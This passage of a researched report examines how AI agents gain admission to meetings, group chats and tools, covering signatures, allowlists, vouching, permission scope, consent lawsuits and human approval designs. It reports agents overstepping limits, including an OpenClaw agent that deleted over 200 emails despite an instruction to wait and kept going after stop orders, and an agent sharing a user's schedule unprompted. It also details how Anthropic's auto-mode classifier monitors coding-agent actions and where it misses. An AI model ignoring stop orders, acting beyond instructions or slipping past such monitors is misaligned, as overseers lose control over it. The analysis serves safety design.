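Signatures can also be stolen. The simplest ones cover only the website's name, so someone who captures one can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its published list, but the draft provides no faster way to cancel the key, and websites may keep accepting signatures made with it until they refresh their saved copies of the list.

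#### Adoption so far

According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI signs its agents' traffic, and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service does so by default. The directory also lists the web infrastructure companies Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai as checking signatures. Lumar still considers the practice niche on the open web. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, adopted its first draft only in September 2026.

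Some large companies sign only part of their traffic. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that some requests from its Google-Agent software are signed. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October, but that few were signed by the end of the month.

Signatures offer less protection when an operator signs only some of its agent's requests. If it signs 20%, a website that requires a signature would turn away the other 80%, though they are genuine. A website that also accepts unsigned requests under the agent's name would let in any impostor who leaves out the signature. For now, Google recommends that websites also check network addresses and other older signs of identity, Search Engine Journal reported.

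Signatures usually identify a company's agent, which thousands of people may be using at once. A website that blocks the agent because one person misused it also blocks everyone else. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a partial solution called a Hashed User ID. It gives the website a scrambled identifier for the account behind the agent, so the website can act against that account alone. A meeting host would need more than this identifier, because it does not show which attendee brought the notetaker.

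### Entries that outlive their reason

A standing permission normally lasts until somebody removes it, even if the reason for it lasts only a few weeks. A project ends or a client leaves, but the client's notetaker stays on the list. The administrator added the entry to stop approval requests, so nothing prompts them to reconsider it.

Suppose an organisation adds four agents to its list each month and needs each of them for six months. If nobody removes any, the list will contain 96 entries after two years, and only the 24 from the last six months will still be needed. If each entry expired after six months unless somebody renewed it, the list would level off at 24. These numbers are invented, but any list grows like this if people add entries without removing them.

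Software often makes standing permissions hard to remove. Only six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after setting it, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Two others learn from the user's answers but offer no way to reverse what they have learned. Commercial agents generally did better, apart from Claude Cowork's folder permissions. Li and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has no mechanism for revoking a permission, so each product has to provide its own.

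### Listed agents that change

An agent can also change while its allowlist entry stays the same. Its vendor may install a new AI model, add the ability to post messages, or start keeping transcripts longer. The administrator approved the earlier version, but the new one is still admitted because its name or address matches the entry.

A valid signature doesn't show that an agent's software is unchanged. Web Bot Auth ties an agent's identity to its web address, so the operator can replace the agent's keys without changing its identity. The operator can also replace the software behind that address, and the agent's signatures will still be valid.

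Wikipedia approves bots task by task, which deals with part of this problem if the operator reports a change or editors notice it in the bot's public edits. A meeting host has less information, because a notetaker looks the same in the participant list whatever its vendor does with the recording.

An allowlist could record which version of an agent the administrator approved and require a new decision after an update. But if the agent runs on its vendor's computers, the administrator usually has to trust the vendor about which version is running. Frequent updates would also bring back the repeated requests that the list was supposed to prevent. As a compromise, the system could ask again only when an agent gains new access or its vendor changes how it uses data, but the administrator would still depend on the vendor to announce changes in data use.

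The trusted party may also have planned the change from the start. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* describes the XZ attack, in which somebody posing as an ordinary developer, most likely on behalf of a state, spent two years gaining maintainer status for a popular Linux utility. The attack was nearly the worst malware incident in the internet's history. It involved a supposed person, not an AI agent, but it shows the limit of approving anyone on their record, because a careful review of the developer's record could have found two years of apparently good work.

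### Lists based on vouching

Some open-source projects now let trusted members decide who goes on the list. In February 2026 the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system for projects that receive many worthless AI-generated pull requests. Willison (2026) writes that people cannot contribute unless someone has vouched for them, and that a project can "denounce" the worst offenders to block them. Vouch is still experimental, but the terminal program Ghostty uses it.

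Writing as mitchellh, in *Vouch*, Hashimoto argues that the effort of understanding a project and preparing a change used to discourage most unqualified contributors. AI tools have removed much of that effort, so projects need to state explicitly whom they trust. The process is simple:

1. A newcomer introduces themselves in the project's public discussion pages.
2. A member with permission to change the code replies with the word "vouch", and the software adds the newcomer's username to a text file.
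3. When someone opens a pull request, the software looks for their name in the file. It can automatically close requests from anyone who isn't listed.

Each project sets its own standards for vouching and can decide what unlisted people may still do. An entry contains a username and, optionally, the platform it belongs to. The format has no field for an expiry date, so an entry lasts until a member removes it.

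Vouch checks people but automatically lets through accounts marked as bots. This may be reasonable when the project installed the bots itself, but it means Vouch does not check agents as such. An agent working through a person's ordinary account would need that person to be vouched for, and that approval would then cover the agent too.

*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) argues that knowing the contributor is no longer enough, and that reviewers also need evidence about the particular change. A trusted member may submit work that an AI agent largely wrote, while a newcomer may have carefully reviewed everything their agent produced. Vouching for a contributor could therefore determine who gets a reviewer's attention, but it can't replace the review.

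*To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how open-source projects govern AI contributions, cites a different approach, in which the monitoring project Jaeger proposed limiting pull requests from new contributors. Such limits reduce the volume of poor work without requiring newcomers to know anybody, but they also slow down good newcomers.

Vouch can also read other projects' lists, so that someone trusted in one project is automatically trusted in another. This saves work, but it lets the least careful project decide for the others. Suppose ten projects accept each other's vouchers and each would refuse 90% of bad applicants. If their judgements are independent and a bad applicant tries all ten, the chance that every project refuses is 0.9^10, or about 35%, compared with 90% for a single project on its own.

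Real projects would probably do better than this, because their judgements overlap and they can share denunciations as well as vouchers. If the first project to refuse a bad applicant also denounced them, the other nine could block that person in advance. But an unfair denunciation would spread just as quickly, and the person denounced might have to persuade each project separately to ignore it.

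## What admission grants, and to whom it matters

Admission usually grants an agent several powers at once, whether a host clicks "Admit" or an allowlist lets it in. The agent can read or hear what people say, record it, post replies, store copies on its vendor's computers and stay until somebody removes it. Whoever approves the agent may be willing to grant one of these powers but have no way to refuse the rest.

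Claude Meetings, which adds Anthropic's Claude to Google Meet calls, shows how much admission can grant. The beta began on 12 November, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Anthropic says that Claude can begin work "while people are still talking", using the apps that people have connected (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic launches new suits of AI office productivity tools*). The table adds details from Sugue (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls*, and Blake (2026), in *Claude Meetings Brings Live AI Help to Google Meet*.

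| Power | What it covers in Claude Meetings |
|---|---|
| Reading and listening | The conversation and what people show on screen |
| Recording | A transcript, a summary and descriptions of the screen, but no audio |
| Posting and acting | Answers in the chat, new documents, and searches in connected apps |
| Storing elsewhere | A page in Claude, with the option of sending transcripts to services such as Gong and Otter |
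| Staying | Up to eight hours |

The harm from one mistaken approval depends largely on how much admission lets the agent do. An unwanted agent that can only post reminders is a nuisance, but one that records can create evidence. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers have begun ejecting notetakers from meetings. A transcript keeps the jokes and quickly corrected remarks that human minutes leave out, and an opponent in a lawsuit can demand the transcript. Letting an outside bot hear a conversation with a lawyer can also end the conversation's legal confidentiality.

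### Access that agents don't need

In *Exploring the Security and Privacy Risks of Chatbots in Messaging Services*, Edu, Mulligan and colleagues (2022) measured which permissions bots request on the chat platform Discord. They collected 20,915 bots from top.gg, the leading repository of Discord bots, and found valid permission requests for 15,525. Of these, 8,521 (55%) requested administrator permission, which includes every other permission and overrides the restrictions on individual channels.

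That figure counts requests and doesn't show how many bots needed such power, though a moderation bot may need a lot. But many bots also asked for permissions that administrator permission already includes, which suggested to Edu and colleagues that some developers didn't fully understand the permission system. Only 676 of the bots, or 4.35%, linked to a privacy policy, so people who installed the others would have struggled to find out what happened to their data.

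Other members can also use a bot's excess power. Discord left developers to check whether the person giving a bot a command had permission to do what the command did. If a bot skipped this check, an ordinary member could use it to do something their own account couldn't, such as banning someone. Edu and colleagues searched the public code of 925 JavaScript bots and found no such check in 27% of them. They also reported none in 97% of 718 Python bots, but they searched for only four ways of writing a check, all typical of JavaScript, so the Python figure is probably much too high.

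To look for actual misuse, the researchers put each of 500 popular bots in its own private test server. They filled the servers with fake conversation and planted a web link, an email address and two documents that would raise an alert if anybody used them. One bot, Melonian, set off the alerts for the link and a document, although none of its features required opening either. The bot's account then posted a message beginning "wtf is this", so its developer had apparently logged in to look around.

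The test flagged one bot in 500, but it could detect only someone opening a planted item, so it would have missed a bot that silently copied the whole conversation.

*Bots can Snoop* (Chou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much unneeded access a bot had in one Discord group. The bot answered messages that began with the command "?go" by posting links to programming tutorials. Between November 2019 and October 2020 the group's members wrote 246,685 messages, of which 580 contained the command. The bot could read every message, including one into which somebody had accidentally pasted an email address. It could also see who had written each message, which it didn't need to know to recommend a tutorial.

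Both measurements are now out of date. A January 2022 update limited the tutorial bot to messages that use its registered commands, and the platforms' rules have also changed. *Bot Among Us* (Chou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what bots can read on several platforms.

| Platform | What a bot can read | Where members can see this |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | Messages that mention it or use its commands; everything if it passes a review by Discord | On the installation screen, and later in the desktop app |
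| Telegram | The same, unless its developer switches off "privacy mode" | In the member list, but only after someone has added the bot |
| LINE | Everything | Nowhere |
| WhatsApp | Everything, because software runs an ordinary user account | Nowhere, and the bot looks like a person |

A restrictive default helps only if developers keep it. *Bots can Snoop* found that 718 of 1,577 Telegram bots (45.5%) had privacy mode switched off in data from 2015 to 2019. Neither that study nor the one by Edu and colleagues measured how far the newer rules have reduced excess access.

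#### How scope changes the cost of a mistake

The amount that one wrongly admitted agent can read is roughly:

**messages exposed = messages per day × share the agent can read × days until removal**

Suppose a group writes 500 messages a day, and that 0.24% of them are commands, as in the tutorial bot's group.

| The agent can read | Someone removes it after | Messages exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 180 days | 90,000 |
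| Everything | 7 days | 3,500 |
| Only its own commands | 180 days | 216 |

Suppose that 100 unwanted agents try to enter 100 such groups, and that any that get in stay for six months before someone removes them. If gatekeepers stop 40 of them, the other 60 can read 5.4 million messages. If gatekeepers stop 80, the total falls to 1.8 million. If they still stop only 40 but each agent can read only its own commands, the total falls to about 13,000. In this example, limiting what agents can read reduces the total far more than doubling the number of agents stopped.

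The calculation treats all messages as equally sensitive, which they aren't, and it ignores what an agent might post. It also doesn't help with notetakers, since a notetaker that hears only part of a meeting can't do its job. Protection against notetakers has to come from limits on how long they stay, what they keep and who can read their notes.

### One person agrees for everyone

When someone admits an agent to a shared space, the other members are exposed to it too. On every platform covered by *Bot Among Us*, an administrator can add a bot to a group without the other members' consent.

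In October 2024 the study surveyed 374 people, recruited online, who had seen or used bots in messaging apps. Most answered about WhatsApp (244 people), Discord (83) or Telegram (40). Only 41.7% correctly identified which messages a bot in their app could access. The most common mistake on WhatsApp and Discord was thinking that a bot received only the messages it needed. Many Telegram users thought that deleting a message also removed the bot's access to it. People who considered themselves knowledgeable were no more likely than others to be right about this.

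Fewer than half of the survey participants always or usually checked for bots when they joined a group. Some thought bots were easy to spot because they greet newcomers, but a bot that only listens does nothing to attract attention. Others relied on whoever had let the bot in. One wrote, "I trust my friends to choose safe to use bots." The survey probably overstates awareness because it excluded people who had never noticed a bot.

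The researchers then explained what bots could access, and the share who agreed that this raised privacy concerns rose from 64.3% to 73.2%. With a bot present, 68.4% said they would avoid sensitive or controversial topics. These figures exclude Discord users because the researchers had mistakenly given them the impression that bots there could read everything. What people say they would do is also weak evidence of what they do. Still, the answers suggest that members say less when a bot is present, which administrators may overlook. Only 14.5% of participants wanted bots to have access to every message.

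Requiring every member's permission would let one reluctant member block an agent that the others wanted. If each of 20 members would independently agree to an agent 95% of the time, all 20 would agree only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Chou and colleagues accept that group decisions are rarely practical. They recommend telling every member when somebody adds a bot, explaining what it can access, and letting members object or opt out of data collection.

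#### Permission to be present and permission to process

Even when everyone agrees to admit an agent, they may not have discussed most of what admission grants. Borges and Gill distinguish consent to an agent's presence from consent to its processing of what people post. They say people confuse the two because most people's expectations come from chatbots they use alone. Such a chatbot stores information about its user for that user, who can usually see it. In Borges's group chats, only Borges could inspect what the agent had stored about everyone else.

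The agent also shared Borges's information with the group. When a friend suggested lunch one Friday, the agent told the group, without Borges's authorisation, that Borges's day looked open apart from a family call at 11 p.m. Members also tried to get gossip out of the agent, and one impersonated Borges to make it act on Borges's behalf. The agent detected the impersonation by checking the details attached to the messages. If it hadn't, the impostor would have been giving orders to an agent with access to Borges's email and credit card.

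Human members can also remember a conversation, take a screenshot or gossip, so some participants in *Bot Among Us* treated anything they wrote in a group as public. But a bot can sit in many groups at once and combine what it finds there. In the Telegram data, three bots were each in more than 100 groups, and 3.6% of about 1.17 million users encountered the same bot in more than one group. These bots could have linked a person's posts across groups, though nobody showed that they did. The groups were public channels, so private groups may differ.

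### Lawsuits over who consented

American courts are now considering whether a host's agreement is enough. Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai in California on 15 August 2025 for recording people without everyone's consent (Top Class Actions, 2025). The plaintiffs in the case, now called *In re Otter.ai Privacy Litigation*, attended meetings but had no Otter accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*.

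eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge* summarises the complaint. If a host has linked an Otter account to Zoom, Teams or Google Meet, the notetaker can allegedly join without anyone's explicit consent. Otter can email participants beforehand, but only if the user switches that feature on. Even people who noticed the recording would have had to read Otter's privacy policy to learn that the company could use it for training.

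Whether a recording is legal depends partly on which law applies. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows recording if one party to the conversation agrees, so a host's consent may be enough. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree.

It also depends on how the law classifies the notetaker. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* describes the question as whether such products are third parties or merely software tools. A participant can't eavesdrop on their own conversation, so if the notetaker is just the host's tool, there may be no eavesdropper. But a tape recorder's maker doesn't benefit from what the host records, whereas the plaintiffs say that Otter also used its recordings to improve its own speech recognition and AI models.

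In August 2026 the judge let the central claims go ahead. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*, the plaintiffs may argue that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper under California law and not simply the host's service provider. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that claims about real-time interception and the collection of voice data also survived. The judge dismissed claims of unauthorised computer access, and found that several plaintiffs had not adequately shown a reasonable expectation of privacy. At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct, if it happened, would break the law, so Otter may still win.

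The class action against Granola concerns a tool that records without a bot joining the call. According to Baird Holm, the complaint alleges that Granola deliberately designed it to record without requiring disclosure to everyone on the call. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* says that if the federal claim fails, the plaintiffs will have to rely largely on California's laws, which would make a nationwide class much harder to justify.

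On 13 January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim brought only under federal law against RingCentral and its customer, Heartland Dental. RingCentral's telephone service had allegedly used AI to transcribe patients' calls to dental clinics without the callers' knowledge. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the complaint didn't invoke any state wiretapping law, so the decision didn't address how a court would treat the same facts under a law like California's.

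In August, Holland & Knight (2026) advised organisations to obtain and document express consent from all participants before any AI processing begins. An admission check that prompts only the host can't meet that standard. Google Meet's setting that prompts each participant would come closer, but it was off by default even before Google paused the rollout.

### When the conditions change

A gatekeeper approves an agent for the people, topics and abilities they know about at the time. Any of these can change an hour later, but most admission checks are not repeated when that happens.

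Claude Meetings has a rule for one such change. Sugue reports that it works as follows:

1. By default, Claude doesn't join a call that includes somebody from outside the organisation.
2. If an outsider joins after the call has started, Claude leaves.
3. An administrator can change the setting so that Claude stays. It then posts a notice in the chat but doesn't reply there, and what guests say still goes into the notes and transcript.

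Under the default, the agent's permission ends when the condition behind it no longer holds, so nobody has to notice the change or find the courage to interrupt. That seems better than relying on a host who is busy greeting the guest.

The administrator's override weakens the rule considerably. A guest is then notified but has no say, and the meeting page stays within the organisation, so the guest presumably can't check what Claude recorded. The rule must also identify outsiders correctly. If it relies on participants' accounts, a client sharing an employee's laptop would not trigger it.

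A change of topic doesn't trigger the rule either. A call about next month's schedule can turn into a discussion of whom to dismiss without anybody joining or leaving. People have to deal with this themselves. In ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), the corporate lawyer Justin Daniels describes refusing to discuss anything substantive until the notetaker is off. This works for someone who knows what they are about to say, but it helps less when a colleague unexpectedly mentions an illness.

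Permissions given in a meeting can also outlast it. Each person must allow Claude to use their connected tools, but Claude asks only the first time. Someone who agreed so that Claude could look up a sales figure for three colleagues has also agreed for later calls with other people.

#### New audiences and new abilities

An agent with a memory can carry information from one group of people to another. Borges's agent pointed out that something sensitive from a private chat could leak if a group conversation later loaded the same memory file. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* describes a narrower arrangement for Claude in the workplace chat service Slack. Administrators decide which channels share a memory and tools, so an agent set up for sales doesn't pass what it has learned to one set up for engineering, though everyone in the same set of channels still shares one agent. Administrators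 can also see a log of what Claude did and who asked for it.

Agents can gain abilities after a group has accepted them. Borges introduced the agent to its first group on 9 February 2026, when its words appeared as marked passages within Borges's own messages. Three days later it had its own phone number. Its lasting memory and its access to Borges's calendar and email grew during February and March. Each addition solved a practical problem, and Borges says none came from a plan to create a social being. But friends who had accepted a few marked messages were soon talking to an agent that could remember them and act through Borges's accounts. A friend group may have no administrator responsible for noticing such changes.

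### Removing an agent

Removing an agent completely takes three separate steps:

1. Someone ends its presence, for example by ejecting it from the call or the group.
2. Someone cancels its access tokens. A token is a credential that lets one service use another without asking for a password each time.
3. Whoever holds copies of the data deletes them.

The button beside an agent's name may only remove the agent from the chat. The app can still hold a working token for the files or customer records that somebody once connected to it.

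People who object to an agent may not be able to remove it themselves. Users can pause Claude or remove it from a call, according to Blake, but a participant who objects to Calendly's Notetaker has to ask the host. Asking can be awkward, especially for a salesperson whose customer brought the agent. Amy Dufrane, who runs a company that certifies human resources staff, suggested to the Associated Press that employees say company policy forbids recording, so that the company takes the blame.

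An instruction to stop may also fail. The plaintiffs in the Otter case allege that Otter recorded sensitive meetings, including job interviews and medical consultations, even after participants had tried to disable it (MLex, *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai*, 2026). Otter asked the court to dismiss the case, and the allegation has not yet gone to trial.

Copies are the hardest part to undo. None of the messaging platforms in *Bot Among Us* can make a bot delete its copy of a message it has received. Telegram doesn't notify bots when somebody deletes a message, so a developer who wanted to honor the deletion wouldn't know about it. A notetaker's transcript may already be in several places, including participants' inboxes and any outside service that received it.

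#### Long-lived access

When access lasts, attackers can steal it and use it, as they did to take Salesforce data in August 2025. Many companies had connected Drift, a website chat tool owned by the software firm Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Attackers stole the tokens for those connections and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies, including some that sell security products. Salesloft and Salesforce then cancelled the tokens, which stopped further copying but didn't recover the stolen data.

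The theft succeeded without any of those companies approving anything new. Each had admitted Drift earlier, probably for good reasons, and reviewing the request more carefully would not have revealed the later theft. Since each connection depended on the same vendor, one breach there exposed all of them. A company that had stopped using the chat tool but left the connection in place would have been taking this risk without any benefit.

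Expiry dates limit such losses even if nobody foresees them. If a token lasts 30 days and a thief steals it at a random moment, it will work for another 15 days on average. A token with no expiry works until somebody notices the theft. The difference can be smaller, because many services issue a second, longer-lived token that renews the first automatically, and a thief may take both. An expiry date therefore protects most when a person must confirm that the agent is still needed before the token is renewed, though this gives that person another request to read.

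## Designs that make a human check more effective

A more effective check must make gatekeepers' decisions more useful or require fewer of them. Most of the evidence on such designs comes from drug alerts and coding commands. Nobody appears to have tested these designs with hosts who admit agents to meetings.

### Fewer requests, ranked by seriousness

Software with severity tiers sorts requests by how much harm they could do and handles each tier differently. Hospital software might refuse to order the most dangerous drug combinations, interrupt the doctor about moderately dangerous ones and display a note about the rest.

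Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared 71,350 alerts from a year of hospital care at two academic medical centres. Both centres' ordering software used the same service to check for dangerous drug combinations, but only one centre ranked its alerts by severity.

| Alert | Accepted with tiers | Accepted without tiers |
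|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

The tiered software gave doctors no way to override the most severe drug-interaction alerts, so their 100% acceptance rate isn't evidence that they paid attention. The moderately severe alerts are a fairer test, and doctors at the hospital with tiers accepted almost three times as many of them as doctors at the other hospital. The slide *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* suggests that doctors at the hospital with tiers had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. But the two hospitals can differ in many ways besides their software, and accepting an alert isn't always right.

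Later evidence from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston also supports this. In May 2015 the hospital replaced its strongly tiered software with a commercial system that interrupted doctors for every tier of alert. Doctors could now override even the most severe alerts. Interruptions about drug combinations rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance fell from 29.3% to 7.5% for moderately severe alerts and from 100% to 8.4% for the most severe. The new system included more trivial alerts, but acceptance also fell for identical pairs of drugs, such as the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach medicine omeprazole (from 29.6% to 8.9%).

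In March 2016 the hospital turned off the least severe alerts, which halved the interruptions. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%, so the number of alerts seems to explain only a small part of the collapse. The new software had also moved the alerts to the end of the process, when a doctor was ready to sign, and let the doctor dismiss a whole batch with one click. A meeting platform could avoid showing the alert too late by asking the host about a notetaker when somebody adds it to the invitation, instead of when the call begins.

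*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports a similar change at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center. The hospital stopped showing intermediate-severity alerts and kept the severe ones. Among orders that triggered a single alert, the number of drug-interaction alerts fell from 19,217 in a five-month period before the change to 4,461 in a five-month period after it, and the acceptance rate rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

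Even that small rise may not mean that doctors paid more attention. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, and the number of severe alerts was the same in both periods, overall acceptance would still have risen from 2.1% before the change to 3.9% after it. The hospital's records cannot rule this out because they do not separate the two kinds of alert in the earlier period.

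The best evidence for showing fewer alerts comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, which measured the drugs patients received rather than what doctors clicked. The units switched, in random order, to software that showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Patients then received 12% fewer of those combinations, with a plausible range of 5% to 18%. Four of the units had not used such alerts before, so part of the benefit may have come from having any alerts.

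A meeting platform could sort agents into tiers, admitting a vetted notetaker with a notice, interrupting the host to ask about an unfamiliar one and refusing any that the organisation forbids. Google Meet's two queues are a simple version of this. Tiers could also make harmful agents more common among the requests that the host reviews. If one request in 1,000 is bad and the platform correctly admits 900 of the acceptable ones automatically, the host sees one bad request in 100. A filter that removes bad requests makes them rarer among those the host sees.

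Whoever ranks the agents has to rank them correctly, because a harmful agent put in the routine tier will enter with hardly any scrutiny.

### An automatic check before the person

Anthropic's auto mode goes further and handles most requests without a person. It approves a coding agent's actions, not its admission to a shared space. Anthropic's engineering post describes how it routes them:

1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do actions covered by a narrow rule the user has written.
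2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because the user can review them later through the project's version history.
3. An AI model called a classifier looks at everything else. It first gives a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons about the action more carefully before it decides.
5. When it blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way, or asks the user.
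6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system returns to manual approval. If Claude is running without anyone to ask, the process ends.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.

The second look avoids many interruptions but lets more unwanted actions through. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of those that went beyond what the user wanted. Adding the second look would have blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not approved overwriting the project's history. An automatic check on notetakers could make the same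 mistake if it treated a meeting invitation as permission to record.

The rule for returning to manual approval also limits what a person can contribute. It brings in the user when the classifier keeps blocking the agent, but if the classifier mistakes a dangerous action for a safe one, the action goes ahead without a prompt to the user.

#### What a person adds

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers shows what would happen if a person reviewed those missed actions as well. Let a be the automatic check's catch rate, and m the share of its misses that a person catches. If either of them can refuse a request, the combined rate is:

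**combined catch rate = a + (1 − a) × m**

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (a = 89.0%). Testers refused six of the 116 it missed (m = 5.2%). Adding those six refusals would have raised the total stopped to 943, or 89.6%.

Testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If the two kinds of error had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, and the difference is larger than chance would normally produce. People tended to miss the same commands as the software, perhaps because those commands looked more like ordinary work. A second check adds most when it detects different problems from the first. Even a generally inattentive host who knows that nobody invited a particular notetaker has information that a classifier may not have.

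The testers were also answering a stream of prompts. Someone who saw only a few doubtful requests a week might do much better, though Anthropic did not test this. If such a person caught half of the 116, the combined rate would be 94.5%.

Yan's experiment weakly suggests that moderately reducing the number of prompts is not enough. When automatic review cut the prompts from 18 to ten, participants approved slightly more of the overreaching actions than people who answered every prompt. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that participants paid closer attention. Ten prompts within two minutes may still be too many, so the result is little evidence of how a host who gets one request a week would respond.

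#### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic compared flagged Claude Code sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if its severity was at least 7, the score for damage such as deleting rows from a live company database. Anthropic reports that auto mode also did better at every other severity level it tested.

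The comparison was not randomised, since users chose their own mode. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If users ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 260 auto mode sessions, then rates of 6.3% and 2.4% would both amount to about six sessions with serious harm. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which could give the systems more to flag. Anthropic did not publish the number of flagged sessions, so nobody else can check whether this affected the comparison.

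Some users keep manual approval for particular kinds of work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use auto mode. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all of his own coding but reads each code review himself before Claude sends it to a colleague. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they aren't a fair sample of users. Still, both engineers wanted a person to decide when an action would affect somebody else, as admitting an agent to a shared space always does.

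### Steps that require attention

Some designs require the person to do something relevant to the decision before they can approve. Number matching is a common example. Many employers ask staff to confirm each workplace login on their phone. An attacker with a stolen password can keep sending requests until the employee taps "Approve" by mistake or to make them stop. With number matching, the login screen displays a short number that the employee has to type into the phone. Someone who did not start the login can't see the number, so a reflexive tap no longer lets the attacker in. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for push notifications from its Authenticator app in 2023.

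Employees can get used to this step too. Someone who logs in several times a day may copy the number without checking the app's name or the login's location. An attacker who runs a convincing fake login page can show the employee the right number and have them type it in. But the step still protects inattentive employees against unexpected requests, because they don't have the number to enter.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested something similar for security dialogs in *Your Attention Please* (2013). Some of their designs held back the risky option until the user had attended to the most important information. In one experiment, participants answered the same dialog many times before critical information appeared in a part of it that had never mattered. People with these designs were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people with an ordinary dialog. But if only 14%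 of people notice such a change unaided, as in the experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, tripling that share would still leave more than half missing it.

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan required much more effort to override an alert. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a year there. To override an alert about a prohibited drug combination, a doctor had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed daily, then enter it with a reason. After removing repeats, the researchers counted 170 alerts. Doctors cancelled the order in 59 cases and overrode the alert in the other 111 (65.3%).

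That override rate looks similar to those in hospitals where one click is enough, but it probably means something different, because nobody can contact a pharmacist, get a password and type it in without noticing the alert. The researchers also found no recorded harm from the drug combinations that doctors went ahead with. However, the study had no comparable group using an ordinary dialog, so it can't show how many orders the password stopped. The extra effort did not produce useful explanations, since nearly all the doctors gave their reason as "others".

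For an admission request, a relevant step would be one that the host can't complete without knowing something about the agent. Typing "admit" or copying the agent's name wouldn't qualify. A platform could show a number to the person who brought the notetaker, who would have to give it to the host. The host would then know that somebody in the meeting had taken responsibility for the agent.

Such steps suit rare decisions. If each one takes 20 seconds, a host with two requests a week spends less than a minute on them. A programmer with 100 prompts a day spends more than half an hour, and so has a strong reason to turn the prompts off.

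### Refusal as the default

Every check needs a rule for unanswered requests. Calendly's Notetaker, for example, treats silence as a refusal. If silence counted as approval, agents would get in whenever the gatekeeper was too busy to answer.

Suppose a host leaves 30 requests unanswered, three of them from unwanted agents. Approval by default admits those three, while refusal by default turns away 27 acceptable agents. Refusal is the better default if admitting an unwanted agent does more than nine times as much harm as turning away an acceptable one. That may well be the case in a confidential meeting, because the host can admit a refused notetaker later but can't erase what an unwanted one has already recorded.

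Approval by default can make sense for actions that are easy to undo. Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This would be a poor fit for a recorder waiting in a meeting lobby.

Refusal by default also creates extra work. The Hokkaido software cancelled an order unless the doctor obtained a password. Some doctors dismissed the alert, found that they had lost the order, re-entered it and then contacted the pharmacist. The system logged 1,449 alerts over the year, but only 531 remained after the researchers merged repeats from the same day.

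Some defaults need to hold even when the user objects. Auto mode has a category of "hard denies", which includes sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. The classifier should never approve these actions, even at the user's request. A user who still wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This is less absolute than the hospital's ban on the most dangerous drug combinations, but a hurried "yes" is not enough to authorize the action.

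### Enforcement outside the agent

A default works only if the agent can't bypass it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an OpenClaw agent to a personal email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue used a phone to order it to stop, but it kept going, and Yue had to run to the computer it was working on.

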